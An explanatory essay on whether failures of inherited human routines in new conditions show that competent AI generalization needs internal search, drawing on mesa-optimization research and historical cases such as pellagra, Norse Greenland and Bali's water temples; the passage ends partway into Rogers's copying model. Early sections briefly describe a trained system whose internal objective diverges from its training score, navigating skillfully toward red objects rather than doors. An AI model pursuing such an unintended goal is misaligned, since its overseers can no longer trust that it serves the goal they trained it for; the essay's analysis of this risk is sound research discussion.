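# Do failures of inherited routines in new conditions show that generalization needs search?

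## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

People learn most of what they can do from others, often without fully understanding why it works. A practice learned from others and followed without that understanding is an *inherited routine*. Such routines can work for generations and then fail when circumstances change. These failures interest researchers in human evolution and artificial intelligence (AI) because they seem to bear on what a mind or a machine needs to act well in new conditions.

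Suppose the people of a valley sow their beans when a certain tree flowers, as their grandparents did. The rule works because the warmth that opens the flowers usually arrives after the last frost, though nobody in the valley thinks of it that way. Some families move to a higher valley, where the tree flowers after warm afternoons but night frosts continue for weeks. They sow at flowering and the seedlings die. A newcomer who asked what beans need, watched for night frosts and compared a few sowing dates would probably have grown a crop.

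Some people who think about AI take cases like this as evidence about machines. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Inherited routines fail in new conditions.
2. People who plan flexibly adapt to the same conditions.
3. The difference between them is search: the planners compare possible actions by their likely results, and the followers of routine do not.
4. So an AI system that is competent far from the conditions of its training must contain an internal optimizer, that is, a process of its own that searches for whatever scores well on some objective.

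Each step of the argument has a gap. The newcomer in the high valley compared dates, but she also went out and looked at the frost, and the comparison would have been worthless without that information. Solving problems in general takes gathering information, building and correcting a picture of the world, choosing a plan, carrying it out and noticing when it has gone wrong. Crediting the whole difference to search therefore needs an argument. The failure of one rule also doesn't show much about a large stock of rules. A family that also followed the rule "never sow beans while there is frost on the grass at dawn" would have kept its crop without comparing anything. The last step infers from people to machines, and from search happening somewhere to search happening inside the trained system.

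### Rules, search and planning

A *heuristic* is a rule that maps a type of situation straight to an action, without comparing alternatives. "Sow when the tree flowers" is both a heuristic and an inherited routine, but a heuristic doesn't have to be inherited. A driver may teach herself to brake whenever a ball rolls into the road. An inherited routine can also include comparison, in which case it is not a heuristic. For example, a father may teach his children to walk three fields every spring and plant the one that looks most likely to drain.

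*Search* means considering several candidate actions or plans and choosing among them by their predicted results. A chess player who imagines three replies and works out where each leads is searching. A thermostat doesn't search, because it just turns the heating on below a set temperature. To search, a system needs a way to predict results, usually a *world model*, which is an internal representation it uses to predict what follows from an action. For example, a person with a mental map of a town can use it to predict where a left turn leads.

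*General-purpose search* is a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it, by whatever internal method. A route planner is a modest example, since it returns a route between any two addresses. Because the definition allows any internal method, it includes procedures that don't compare candidate solutions. The textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, for example, accepts any solvable set and computes the answer directly. Some researchers count this as search, while others find that absurd. A chess program does compare many moves, but it can only play chess. Much of the disagreement over whether capable systems "search" arises because some people use the word to mean comparing candidates and others use it to mean taking a goal and returning a plan.

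A system can also combine heuristics with search. Someone trying to get through a maze can ignore the walls when estimating the distance to the exit, then explore the corridors with the shortest estimates first. They are still searching, but this heuristic saves most of the work. People planning an ordinary week do something similar when they look for a free hour, then for a shop near where they will be at that hour, without comparing whole plans. So whether a system searches may be a matter of degree.

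Psychologists and computer scientists draw a related distinction between *model-free* and *model-based* choice. A model-free chooser acts on stored values of actions, built up from past results. A model-based chooser works the action out from a world model. Take a commuter who can drive to work over a bridge or through a tunnel. The simplest model-free rule for updating the stored value $Q$ of an option after a trip with payoff $r$ is

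$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast old experience gives way to new. Say the bridge has a stored value of 10, the tunnel has 6, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. One night the bridge closes, and a trip that way is now worth 0. After $n$ wasted trips the stored value of the bridge is $10 \times 0.9^n$, which first drops below 6 when $n$ is 5. The model-free commuter therefore drives to a closed bridge five times before changing route. A model-based commuter who hears of the closure on the radio deletes the bridge from the map, recomputes, and takes the tunnel the same morning. The example flatters the model-based commuter, who had a radio. With no news of the closure, both would have driven to the bridge on the first day.

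The *training distribution* is the range of situations in which a system or tradition developed, and how often each occurred. For the bean growers, it is all the springs their ancestors lived through in the lower valley, with mild ones common and harsh ones rare. For a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, it is the data or simulated worlds its developers trained it on.

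An *internal optimizer* is a trained system that itself searches for outputs scoring well on an objective it represents. The definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the name *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", because the training process is also an optimizer, one level above the system it produces. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. On their account, plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains also pursue goals by search, which is why humans can do things that are wholly new from evolution's point of view, such as building computers. Hubinger and colleagues offer this comparison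 as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to stand up to close scrutiny. Internal optimizers matter for AI safety because nobody chooses the objective they end up with. Programmers choose the score that training pushes a network to improve, and the internal optimizer's objective may agree with that score in training but differ from it afterwards.

The last pair of terms comes from the study of how practices spread. An *individual learner* uses time and resources to find out what works now. A *copier* adopts what others did. In the high valley, a family that plants a test row every week and loses most of them is learning individually, and neighbors who time their sowing by that family's surviving row are copying. This distinction is separate from whether someone searches. The family could plant its test rows at random, with no prediction behind any of them, and a copier might carefully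 compare several neighbors before deciding whom to follow.

### Three kinds of novelty

"New conditions" covers changes that make quite different demands, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The mildest kind of novelty is a *new situation under the old rules*. The lower valley has its coldest spring in living memory, and the tree flowers a month late. Nobody has sown so late before, but flowering and frost are still linked, so the old rule gives the right answer. Heuristics can handle such novelty whenever they track something that hasn't changed. Success is therefore weak evidence of search, and failure shows only that the rule relied on an accidental connection.

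*Changed causes and effects* means that the same action in what looks like the same situation leads to a different result, as it did for the families in the higher valley. Such changes cause problems for both heuristics and search. A planner who wrongly believes that flowering means the end of frost will compare twenty sowing dates and confidently pick one that kills the beans. Search is only as good as the world model it relies on, so when the world changes, someone has to discover the change first. When planners do adapt to such changes, their success is partly due to learning.

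With *changed goals*, the world stays the same but the aim is different. Suppose a trader offers a high price for green bean plants as early fodder, so that a crop that frost would later kill is now acceptable. The old rule is useless because it only serves the old purpose. Someone with a world model can keep the model, put in the new goal and work out a new sowing date at once. Search has its clearest advantage in this case out of the three. But a learner who had practiced with many different goals might have acquired a rule that treats the goal as part of the situation ("for fodder, sow at the thaw"), and could use it to respond to an unfamiliar goal much as they would to an unfamiliar spring.

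A system can be competent in new conditions without pursuing the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to the doors, wander helplessly, or navigate skillfully to the red objects. In the last case, the system can still navigate, though not toward the goal it was meant to learn. Counting that only as a failure would hide the ability that the argument about search is meant to explain.

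### Where search can happen

Even if competence in new conditions does require search, the search has at least four places to happen.

Search can be spread across generations or training steps. A community tries variants of a tool, people keep and copy the better ones, and after some centuries the tool is excellent, although no one ever compared designs on purpose. *The elephant in the room*, a paper on the psychology of technology, uses the term cumulative technological culture for this gradual accumulation of techniques and tools too complex for any single person to invent, and reports the common view that faithful imitation and innovation drive it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation carry out many billions of steps of learning during their lives, and that in a species without culture nearly all of that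 learning is lost when they die. Culture passes part of it on. Training a neural network is a comparable process, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction improves its score. The finished network may then act by heuristics alone.

This is search in a looser sense than the chess player's, because it sorts by actual results and relies little on prediction. Such sorting takes repeated failures under the new conditions. A tradition can therefore adapt to the high valley after enough seedlings have died there, but it can get the first sowing right only by luck. The same is true of a network whose training has stopped.

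Search can also happen *inside one mind or network*, as when a person silently weighs two routes, or when a network represents several possible plans while computing a single output and picks one by its expected result. The fourth step of the argument is only about this internal search.

A third possibility is search *in written or spoken steps*, as when a committee argues over options or a student crosses out failed attempts at a proof before finding one that works. Many recent language models, which are networks trained to continue text, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and in it they may propose an approach, find a flaw and try another. The network runs once for each fragment of text, taking the text so far as input. Each run could use only simple heuristics for what to write next, while the whole sequence of runs carries out a search.

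Finally, the search can be in a program added from outside. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the same 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues, gives the example of the best Go, chess and shogi programs of the time. Their programmers wrote by hand a procedure that explores possible continuations of a game, and a trained network supplied the heuristics for choosing which moves to explore. Similarly, a driver with a route planner relies on a separate program to search for routes.

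These places differ in what an outsider can find out. When the search is in an added program, an outsider can read its objective in the code. When it is in written steps, a reader can at least inspect the text, although the text may not reflect everything that went into the answer. When it is inside a network, finding the objective means working out what billions of numbers do. People worried about AI systems with unintended goals have the most reason to care about this last case, but the failures of human routines do not by themselves show that the search must be inside the network rather than in one of the other places.

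### Culture as the rival explanation

The argument relies on the view that humans succeed because clever individuals work things out where tradition fails them. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard University, is the best-known critic of that view. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over many generations, and that the power of individual brains explains much less than people suppose. They say natural selection added some 56 billion neurons to the human lineage over about two million years chiefly because they helped people learn from others and pass knowledge on, rather than solve problems alone. They also note that several people have often arrived at the same invention independently, as with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, and take this as a sign that the necessary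 ideas were already circulating and no single genius was essential.

Henrich and Muthukrishna's theory predicts that larger populations will invent more, since they produce more ideas and lose fewer of them by chance. It also predicts that connections between people will help up to a point and then do harm, because people in a very tightly connected population may all settle on an early solution before a better one has matured. They illustrate this with the electric car, which made up more than a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900 but nearly vanished for a century after the cheap, long-range Model T arrived in 1908. As statistical evidence, they cite work by Winkler and colleagues, who combined American patents with census data from 1880 to 1940 and found more patents per head in more populous counties, especially where a wide range of surnames suggested diverse backgrounds.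 People with the same surname patented more in the more diverse counties.

This is good evidence that the same person is more inventive in a richer network, but it doesn't show how that person combines the ideas the network supplies. Someone may put two known ideas together by accident, or may imagine several combinations and judge which would work. Henrich and Muthukrishna allow for both serendipity and insight. They also hold that culture changes how people think by supplying tools such as counting systems and fractions. If so, skill at planning may itself be partly inherited from culture, and culture and search are not exclusive alternatives.

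AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argued over this point in a 2022 online discussion. It began with the claim that training tends to produce heuristics, because search uses computation that a better rule could have used. A critic objected that search seems central to what humans can do, and asked what an equally capable system without it would look like. The defender of heuristics replied that humans succeed through cultural intelligence, in which language and mimicry let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale, and that individuals are not especially good at thinking or searching. The critic accepted that culture matters but denied that this was evidence against search. The critic argued that a bundle of heuristics could build a printing press or a steam engine only after a long process of evolutionary trial and error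 had produced the right heuristics, whereas humans built steam engines without breeding generations of better steam engineers.

The defender of heuristics and the critic were partly answering different questions. The defender was explaining why humans outdo other species, and the critic was saying that search is useful to any species. Both could be right if apes also search and lack only the culture. They also found that they meant different things by "search". Genetic trial and error is far too slow to have produced the steam engine, but the process Henrich has in mind is cultural trial and error, in which workshops copy and modify one another's machines over decades, and that could have produced it.

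Another reply to the cultural account is that the same puzzle returns even if the right unit to study is a whole society. On this view, societies find good techniques much faster than they could by trying heuristics blindly and spreading the ones that work, so they too must be doing something more. The strength of this reply depends on the problem. A device with 20 design choices, each with two options, has $2^{20}$ versions, a little over a million. If the device works only when every choice is right, blind trial has to go through hundreds of thousands of versions on average, and no society has the time. If each choice improves the device a little by itself, people can change one thing at a time, keep whatever helps, and reach the best version after 20 comparisons without any foresight. The reply is therefore strong for inventions whose parts are useless until they fit together, but weak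 for those that improve piece by piece. Where it succeeds, it shows that something in the society searches efficiently, but not that the search happens within one person's head.

That leaves three rival conclusions to draw from the failure of inherited routines:

- **Internal search is needed.** A network that handles changed goals with no written reasoning and no added program should then turn out, on inspection, to represent alternative plans and choose among them by their results.
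- **Broad heuristics suffice.** Competence in new conditions should then grow with the variety of past experience, and should break down where a change leaves nothing for the learned rules to track.
- **Search is needed but may sit elsewhere.** Taking away the written steps or the added program, or cutting a community off from further trial and error, should then remove much of the ability to adapt, even though the individual mind or network stays exactly as it was.

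## Historical cases of inherited practices in new environments

Doctors, historians and archaeologists have recorded real cases like that of the bean growers in the high valley. It helps to ask of each case what changed, which routine failed, who adapted, and whether they adapted by planning, by borrowing another group's routine or through slow selection among variants. The answers support the argument for search less well than a quick telling suggests, because several of the people who failed were planning hard but lacked a fact they needed.

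### Crops that traveled without their processing

Farmers in the Americas had grown maize for thousands of years before European ships carried it across the Atlantic. Many of them cooked the kernels in an alkaline solution, such as water with lime or wood ash, a treatment called nixtamalization. Europeans adopted the plant without the treatment. They followed an inherited routine that failed with maize, grinding and boiling it much as they did their other grains.

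The human body gets niacin (vitamin B3) from food and can also make some from tryptophan, an amino acid in protein. Maize contains enough niacin, but it is bound to complex carbohydrates that human digestive enzymes cannot split, and maize is also poor in tryptophan. *Tryptophan Metabolism* explains that a person who lacks both develops pellagra, a disease that causes inflamed skin, diarrhea and dementia and can be fatal. Ordinary cooking does little to help, and *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1* estimates that the body can use only 25 to 30 percent of the bound niacin in cereals. Alkali frees more of it, but *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which the treatment released from 8 to 65 percent of the total. The low end would hardly have protected anyone, so the other foods that American maize growers ate probably mattered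 too.

Pellagra was unknown in Europe before maize arrived. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described it in 1763, and it spread to Italy, France, central Europe, Romania and Turkey. In the United States, farmers began replacing wheat and barley with higher-yielding maize around 1900, and epidemics broke out in the Southeast from 1906. *Pellagra*, a history of the disease in German, estimates about 3 million cases and 100,000 deaths by 1940. It also reports 30,000 cases in South Carolina in 1912, 40 percent of them fatal. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply that one state had a hundredth of the cases but about an eighth of the deaths in a single year. Doctors in the early years may have reported mainly severe cases, so the totals are rough.

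In 1914 Joseph Goldberger, a physician in the US Public Health Service, was given the job of finding the cause of pellagra. He noticed that residents of orphanages and psychiatric hospitals developed the disease while the staff stayed healthy, which would be unexpected for an infection, so he suspected the food. At his urging, two orphanages and an old people's home replaced their maize-based meals with a normal diet of meat, milk and vegetables. The sick residents recovered and the healthy ones stayed well. In 1915 he tried the reverse on eleven prisoners, who agreed to live on maize-based food in return for their release. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* credits Goldberger's experiments with showing that the diet lacked something and that maize did not contain a poison. He could now prevent the disease without knowing what the missing substance was. Two decades later,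 Conrad Elvehjem and colleagues reduced 400 grams of liver to 2.5 grams of a powder that cured the equivalent disease in dogs, and then identified niacin in larger batches.

Pellagra is the historical case that best supports deliberate reasoning. Goldberger proposed a cause, predicted what a change of diet would do, and made the change. But he also had institutions full of patients to compare, which no peasant household had. In the roughly 150 years between Casal's description and the prison trial, many educated physicians weighed explanations without settling on the right one. The people who treated their maize with alkali knew nothing about niacin. Neither they nor the European cooks were searching when they prepared maize, but only the first group had a routine that included the necessary alkali treatment.

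Cassava, a root crop from South America that is now a staple in much of Africa, contains linamarin and similar compounds that release cyanide. People who eat the bitter varieties have to remove most of the poison by long soaking, drying or roasting, but a cook has almost no way to see why the full procedure is necessary. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* discusses an example from Henrich: cyanide does serious harm over the years at levels too low to taste. Someone who tried a shorter method and ate the result would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the extra work was unnecessary.

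Some people who live almost entirely on badly processed bitter cassava develop konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs that mostly affects children and young women. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reports 6,788 cases in published papers up to 2009, but also an estimate of at least 100,000 cases in 2000, based on unofficial reports. *DNA methylation patterns associated with konzo in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives an average diagnosis rate of about 0.9 per 100,000 people a year, but the disease comes in local epidemics. In the Mozambican village of Acordos de Lusaka, *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* records 34 cases per 1,000 people in 1981 and 4 per 1,000 the year after.

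Cassava poisoning only partly fits the pattern of maize, which was carried across an ocean without the instructions for preparing it. *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden* notes that incorrect processing often happens during famine and war. This is presumably because hungry people cannot wait for the roots to soak, so many of the victims may have had an adequate routine and cut it short.

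Diet also matters, because the body uses sulfur from certain amino acids to dispose of cyanide, so a shortage of protein makes the same dose more dangerous. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in Mozambique, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which people of the same ethnic group, living only five kilometers from the victims, had almost no konzo. They lived by the sea, by Lake Victoria, or in the forest and towns, and they ate more fish and meat. If they prepared cassava in the same way as their neighbors, which seems likely, then the same routine crippled people in one village and was safe enough in the next because their diets differed, not because anyone had searched for a better routine.

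### Planners who lacked local knowledge

Robert Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Four men made the final crossing. Three of them got back as far as Cooper Creek, in the country of the Yandruwandha people, where they ran out of supplies in 1861. The Yandruwandha ate flour made from the hard spore cases of a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began eating it too. When the Yandruwandha moved on, nardoo became the three men's main food, according to the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*. Burke and Wills died. The third man, John King, went looking for the Yandruwandha, who took him in and kept him alive.

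Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1). A lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which weakens the muscles and heart. Cooking destroys most thiaminases, but the one in nardoo withstands high temperatures. *Wernicke's encephalopathy* says that the men prepared their flour in the European way and reports speculation that they did not soak the plant long enough. They may have kept eating it because it relieved their hunger. Wills wrote in his diary that nardoo satisfied his appetite completely, even as he became too weak to move. A planner relies on some signal that a plan is going wrong, and hunger, the most obvious signal here, was misleading.

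Nobody can be sure how much the enzyme contributed to the deaths. The National Museum of Australia attributes them to malnutrition, hastened by beriberi. Animal Health Australia (2019) notes that researchers who fed nardoo to sheep did not produce the disease they were looking for, though sheep are a poor guide to starving men because microbes in their stomachs supply thiamine. Sources also disagree about whether the local preparation eliminated the enzyme. The museum says it did, while the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens say it did so only partially and that the Yandruwandha got the vitamins they needed from their varied diet. If the Friends are right, Burke and Wills could have copied every step of the preparation and still fallen ill on a diet of little but nardoo.

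Researchers who study cultural evolution like this story because intelligent, well-equipped men died where local people lived comfortably. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists it among the "motivational narratives" with which they introduce their theory. The story is less tidy than they make it, because the explorers also copied. They learned from the Yandruwandha that nardoo was food, and filled the gap in what they had learned with a routine for flour inherited from Europe. The same deaths can therefore serve as an example of failed planning, incomplete copying or a European routine used in the wrong place. The explorers had also met earlier offers of help with suspicion and sometimes hostility. Better planning might well have saved them at that point by leading them to stay with the people who offered help, rather than by revealing how to treat nardoo.

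The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland ran into difficulty in their home region. Sometime before the mid-nineteenth century they stopped making kayaks. They also lost the umiaq (a larger boat), the bow and arrow, the bird spear and the pronged fishing spear. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, think the likely cause was a massive epidemic that suddenly reduced the population. Only about 140 people were left by the time help came, according to the magazine Up Here. Without boats they spent the summers on land and lived on food they had stored in spring, and without bows they could not hunt caribou. Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10* describes them as having adjusted to these losses but declining in number.

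In the 1860s a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq led a small party of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, to the Inughuit of northwest Greenland. The newcomers reintroduced the kayak and the bow. They also married into the community, and a century later about 38 percent of the population could trace ancestry to them. Much of this account comes from oral histories, which are inconsistent in places, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

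These expert hunters knew the country intimately but did not reinvent a tool their ancestors had used. How much this counts against them depends partly on how long they went without it. Archaeologists had assumed that the kayak disappeared well before 1800. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) reports surprisingly recent radiocarbon dates for a kayak found in the region in 1921. It concludes that people there kept using a local type of kayak until shortly before the colonial period. The hunters may therefore have been without kayaks for a few generations.

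A few generations is a long time to go without a boat, but blind trial is a poor way to arrive at a kayak, because the frame, skin cover and seams are of little use separately. A community of 140 also had few people to spare for experiments, and a bad kayak in Arctic water could kill the person testing it. It is unclear whether anyone tried to build one. They may have decided that hunting walrus and seabirds, which they could get without boats, was a safer use of the short summer, and that decision would also have involved planning. The case does establish that borrowing solved within a few years a problem that the community had left alone or failed to solve by itself for much longer.

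### Norse Greenland

Around 985, a group of Icelandic farmers led by Erik the Red settled in southwest Greenland. They brought cattle, sheep, goats and pigs, and a yearly cycle of grazing and haymaking that their ancestors had developed in Norway and Iceland. By the late fifteenth century the settlements were empty. In a familiar account, the climate cooled and the Norse starved despite plentiful food in the sea, because they insisted on living like Europeans.

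Their bones contradict the part about food. Arneborg, Heinemeier and colleagues (1999), in *Change of Diet of the Greenland Vikings*, examined 27 skeletons from six churchyards. In that part of the world, food from the sea contains relatively more of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than food from the land, and the collagen in a person's bones reflects roughly the last ten years of meals. Chemists express the proportion of carbon-13 as a number, $\delta^{13}\mathrm{C}$, in parts per thousand relative to a standard. Arneborg and colleagues took $-21$ to mean a diet entirely from the land and $-12.5$ a diet entirely from the sea, with a straight line between, so that the marine share is

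$$m = \frac{\delta^{13}\mathrm{C} + 21}{8.5}.$$

Carbon isotopes in the bones of Norse Greenlanders were used to estimate how much of their diet came from the sea. A man from one of the earliest graves had a $\delta^{13}\mathrm{C}$ value of $-18.5$‰, which gives a marine share of 29 percent. A woman in her early twenties who died around 1418 had a value of $-14.4$‰, which gives 78 percent. The marine share across the whole group ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, with the high values toward the end of the settlement period.

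Arneborg, Lynnerup and Heinemeier (2012) followed with a much larger study, *Human Diet and Subsistence Patterns in Norse Greenland AD c.980–AD c.1450*, which used 123 samples from people and 213 from animals. They set the two ends of the scale at $-19.2$ and $-13.4$, which puts the same man at 12 percent and the same woman at 83. The choice of calibration therefore affects the exact shares but not the direction of change. The change was gradual and may have begun with the first settlers, and typical diets passed the halfway mark in the second half of the thirteenth century. Some of the early skeletons may belong to recent immigrants who had grown up on Icelandic food, which would make the shift look bigger than it was. Arneborg and colleagues still conclude that the Norse apparently adapted well to their surroundings, and they doubt that environmental change alone emptied the settlements.

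The settlers changed their farms much less than their diet. Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues (2018), in *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*, describe a long series of small adjustments. Pigs disappeared from the small and medium farms, many poorer households switched to hardier goats, weavers made denser cloth, and people relied more on communal hunts of migrating harp seals. But farming remained the center of life, and the Norse were still building churches in the fourteenth century. By then Inuit hunters had reached the outer fjords, with kayaks, harpoons and the skill to take seals on the ice. Archaeologists have found objects from each people among the remains of the other, but no sign that the Norse adopted harpoons or sealskin clothing. Jackson and colleagues suspect that conformity within the community, and perhaps hostility between the two peoples,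 kept the Norse from doing so.

One Norse routine did fail in the way described in the argument about search. Farmers in Norway and Iceland spread manure on their hayfields to get more hay, and the settlers in Greenland did the same. In Greenland's colder soil, the added organic matter held more water, which froze in winter, delayed the spring thaw and shortened the growing season. A farmer who saw the hay failing might reasonably have spread more manure. Comparing options would not have helped unless the farmer could correctly predict how at least one of them would affect ground ice.

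Other explanations for the end of the colony involve its trade and its small population. The Greenlanders paid for iron and other necessities with walrus ivory, and by about 1400 European merchants could get walrus products from Russia. Greenland had no timber suitable for large seagoing ships, so when foreign traders stopped coming, the colony was cut off. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* presents a model in which a society of specialists loses skills when it becomes too small, and suggests that the Norse settlement, once isolated, may have fallen below the size needed to keep its skills. Estimates of its peak population range from about 1,400 to 5,000.

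The Norse in Greenland lasted more than four centuries and were less rigid than the familiar story suggests, though they were unwilling to redesign their lives from scratch. A household that replaced its cows with goats may have worked out the advantage in advance, copied a luckier neighbor, or seen its cows die and its goats survive. The bones look the same in all three cases, so Norse Greenland is poor evidence for or against the claim that generalization needs search.

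### Bali's water temples

In Bali, professional planners replaced an inherited system and, on the best-known account, did worse. Balinese farmers have grown irrigated rice for at least a thousand years. Farmers who share a water source form an association of about 50 to 400 members, called a *subak*, and the subaks along a river coordinate through a hierarchy of water temples. Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, describe the trade-off they face. If all the farmers plant at once, they need water at the same time, and those downstream may run short. If they stagger their planting, insects and rats can move from one ripening field to the next all year. Flooding and resting the fields together over a wide area starves the pests. Most subaks plant together, presumably because pests do more damage there than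 water shortages.

The temple system is an inherited routine, but it includes deliberation. Elected subak leaders meet at the temples every year to set the planting times, though an individual farmer can follow the schedule without knowing how it affects rats.

In the early 1970s the Indonesian government introduced the Green Revolution, a program of high-yielding rice, fertilizer and pesticides. According to *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, the program required farmers to drop the temple schedules and replant right after each harvest. An INSEAD business school teaching case reports that by 1977 the new rice covered 70 percent of southern Bali's main rice area. Harvests rose at first, but within a year or two farmers and irrigation workers reported chaos over water and pest outbreaks. Officials advised more pesticide, which made matters worse. Harvests recovered only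 after farmers went back to planting at the same time, of their own accord.

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing, who was studying the temples at the time, and the ecologist James Kremer later built a computer model of the rivers and fields and used historical rainfall to compare planting schedules. The temple schedules did far better than the official policy, according to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*. This comparison was itself a search, though people often cite the result as a victory of tradition over planning. Lansing and Kremer reached a different answer from the officials because their model included the pests and the neighbors' water.

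Critics dispute much of this account. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, accuses Lansing of reading the historical sources selectively and omitting local lords' role in managing irrigation. She also repeats a point by the anthropologist Andrew Vayda, that the two main insect pests were much less of a threat before the Green Revolution than after it. If so, the old schedules had never faced those insects in such numbers. Overuse of insecticide may well explain the change. According to *Reducing pesticide risks to farming communities*, it largely caused the outbreaks of brown planthoppers in Asian rice fields by killing their predators. Defenders of the temple account answer that field surveys in Bali during the 1990s found fewer pests where whole subaks rested their fields together.

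The reform changed the seeds, fertilizer, spraying and calendar at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the calendar. The program was also not a failure for the country as a whole. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* reports that average Indonesian rice yields rose from 2 to 4.5 tons per hectare during the 1970s and 1980s. Indonesia, which had been the world's largest rice importer, became self-sufficient by 1984. The case shows only that the planners improved one part of a system and damaged another part that they didn't know had a function.

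How the temple schedules arose is just as uncertain. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a model by Lansing and Kremer suggests that the schedules could have arisen without a designer, through local adjustments over centuries. Other scholars think royal elites shaped the system from above. Brooks and colleagues consider both possibilities but rely on hypothetical scenarios, because the written and archaeological records are too thin. If rulers did plan the schedules, then the routine that worked better than the planners' alternative was also planned.

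### What the case reports cannot show

The table gives the answers for each case. The last column matters most for the argument about search, and it has the weakest evidence.

| Case | What changed | Which routine failed | Who adapted | By what process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize and pellagra | A new staple grain | Grinding and boiling, without alkali | Goldberger and other researchers | Observation, experiment and planning |
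| Cassava and konzo | A poisonous staple, then famine, war or lack of protein | Removing the cyanide, often cut short | No clear example; neighbors with fish and meat escaped | A better diet for other reasons |
| Burke and Wills | Strange country and no supplies | European flour-making, used on nardoo | King | Joining the Yandruwandha |
| Polar Inuit | A sudden fall in population, probably from an epidemic | None; the community lost its boat-making | The whole community, from the 1860s | Borrowing from migrants |
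| Norse Greenland | Colder climate and weaker trade | Manuring and hay farming | Households, over four centuries | Unclear: planning, copying or selection |
| Bali | New rice, chemicals and continuous cropping | None at first; the reform displaced the temple schedules | Farmers | Return to the old routine |

Only the pellagra row has a well-documented example of someone reasoning his way out of the problem, and he used resources that most people in trouble don't have. But the six cases are not a representative sample, because they are in the literature only because something went wrong in a memorable way. When a routine works in a new place, there is usually no epidemic to investigate or ruin to dig up. Cassava is mostly a success, and is a staple for more than 800 million people in about 80 countries. The farming methods that came under great strain in Greenland had already worked well enough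 in Iceland.

Counting only disasters can mislead historians about which approach fails more often. Suppose 1,000 groups carry their routines to new places and 50 meet disaster, while 20 groups try to plan everything afresh and 10 meet disaster. A historian who collects disasters will have 50 stories about failed routines and only 10 about failed planning, even though planning failed half the time and routines failed one time in twenty. Nobody knows the real rates, and routines could just as easily be the approach that fails more often. The bias also depends on who is collecting, because writers who want to show the power of culture look for clever explorers who died, while those who want to show the limits of tradition look for farmers who wouldn't change.

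Even a complete record would not show whether search made the difference, because in these cases the people who did better nearly always knew more, ate better, or had someone to help them. King outlived Burke and Wills with help from other people. The villages five kilometers apart differed in the protein people ate. Goldberger had both a method and a great deal of information, and there is no comparison with someone who had the same information but followed rules of thumb. To separate search from knowledge, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts and the same new problem, and let only one group compare plans before acting.

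## Mathematical models of copying when the environment changes

Since the 1980s, researchers who study human evolution have used mathematical models to work out when copying helps and when it fails. The modeler decides what individuals know, how they choose and when conditions change, which historians cannot do with their cases. The models are far simpler than any real society, but a reader can trace each result to the assumption that produced it and see how much that result depends on search.

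### Rogers's model

The anthropologist Alan Rogers built the best-known of these models to settle a dispute about culture and natural selection. One side argued that selection would have removed the human capacity for culture if culture made people worse at surviving and reproducing, so culture must be useful. Rogers tested that argument on an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988).

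Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states and have two behaviors, one suited to each state. In each generation a shock may occur, after which the two states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, who find out the current state at some loss of fitness, and the others copy a random member of the previous generation. Offspring inherit their parent's way of learning, and the type that does better leaves more offspring.

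While copiers are rare, almost everyone they could copy is an individual learner, so their information is only one generation old. They also avoid the effort of learning for themselves, so they do better than individual learners and spread. As they spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would be observing the environment, and behavior would suit it only by luck. At some intermediate proportion of copiers, the two types do equally well, and the population settles there.

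### How many people copy

*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) uses a version of the model that is easy to work through by hand, and *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms* (Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2023) restates it. The correct action yields $b$ and the wrong one yields $-b$. Individual learning always finds the correct action but reduces the payoff by $k$, which is smaller than $b$, so an individual learner gets $b - k$. In each generation, with probability $d$, a shock resets the environment to one of its two states at random, so half of all shocks leave it unchanged.

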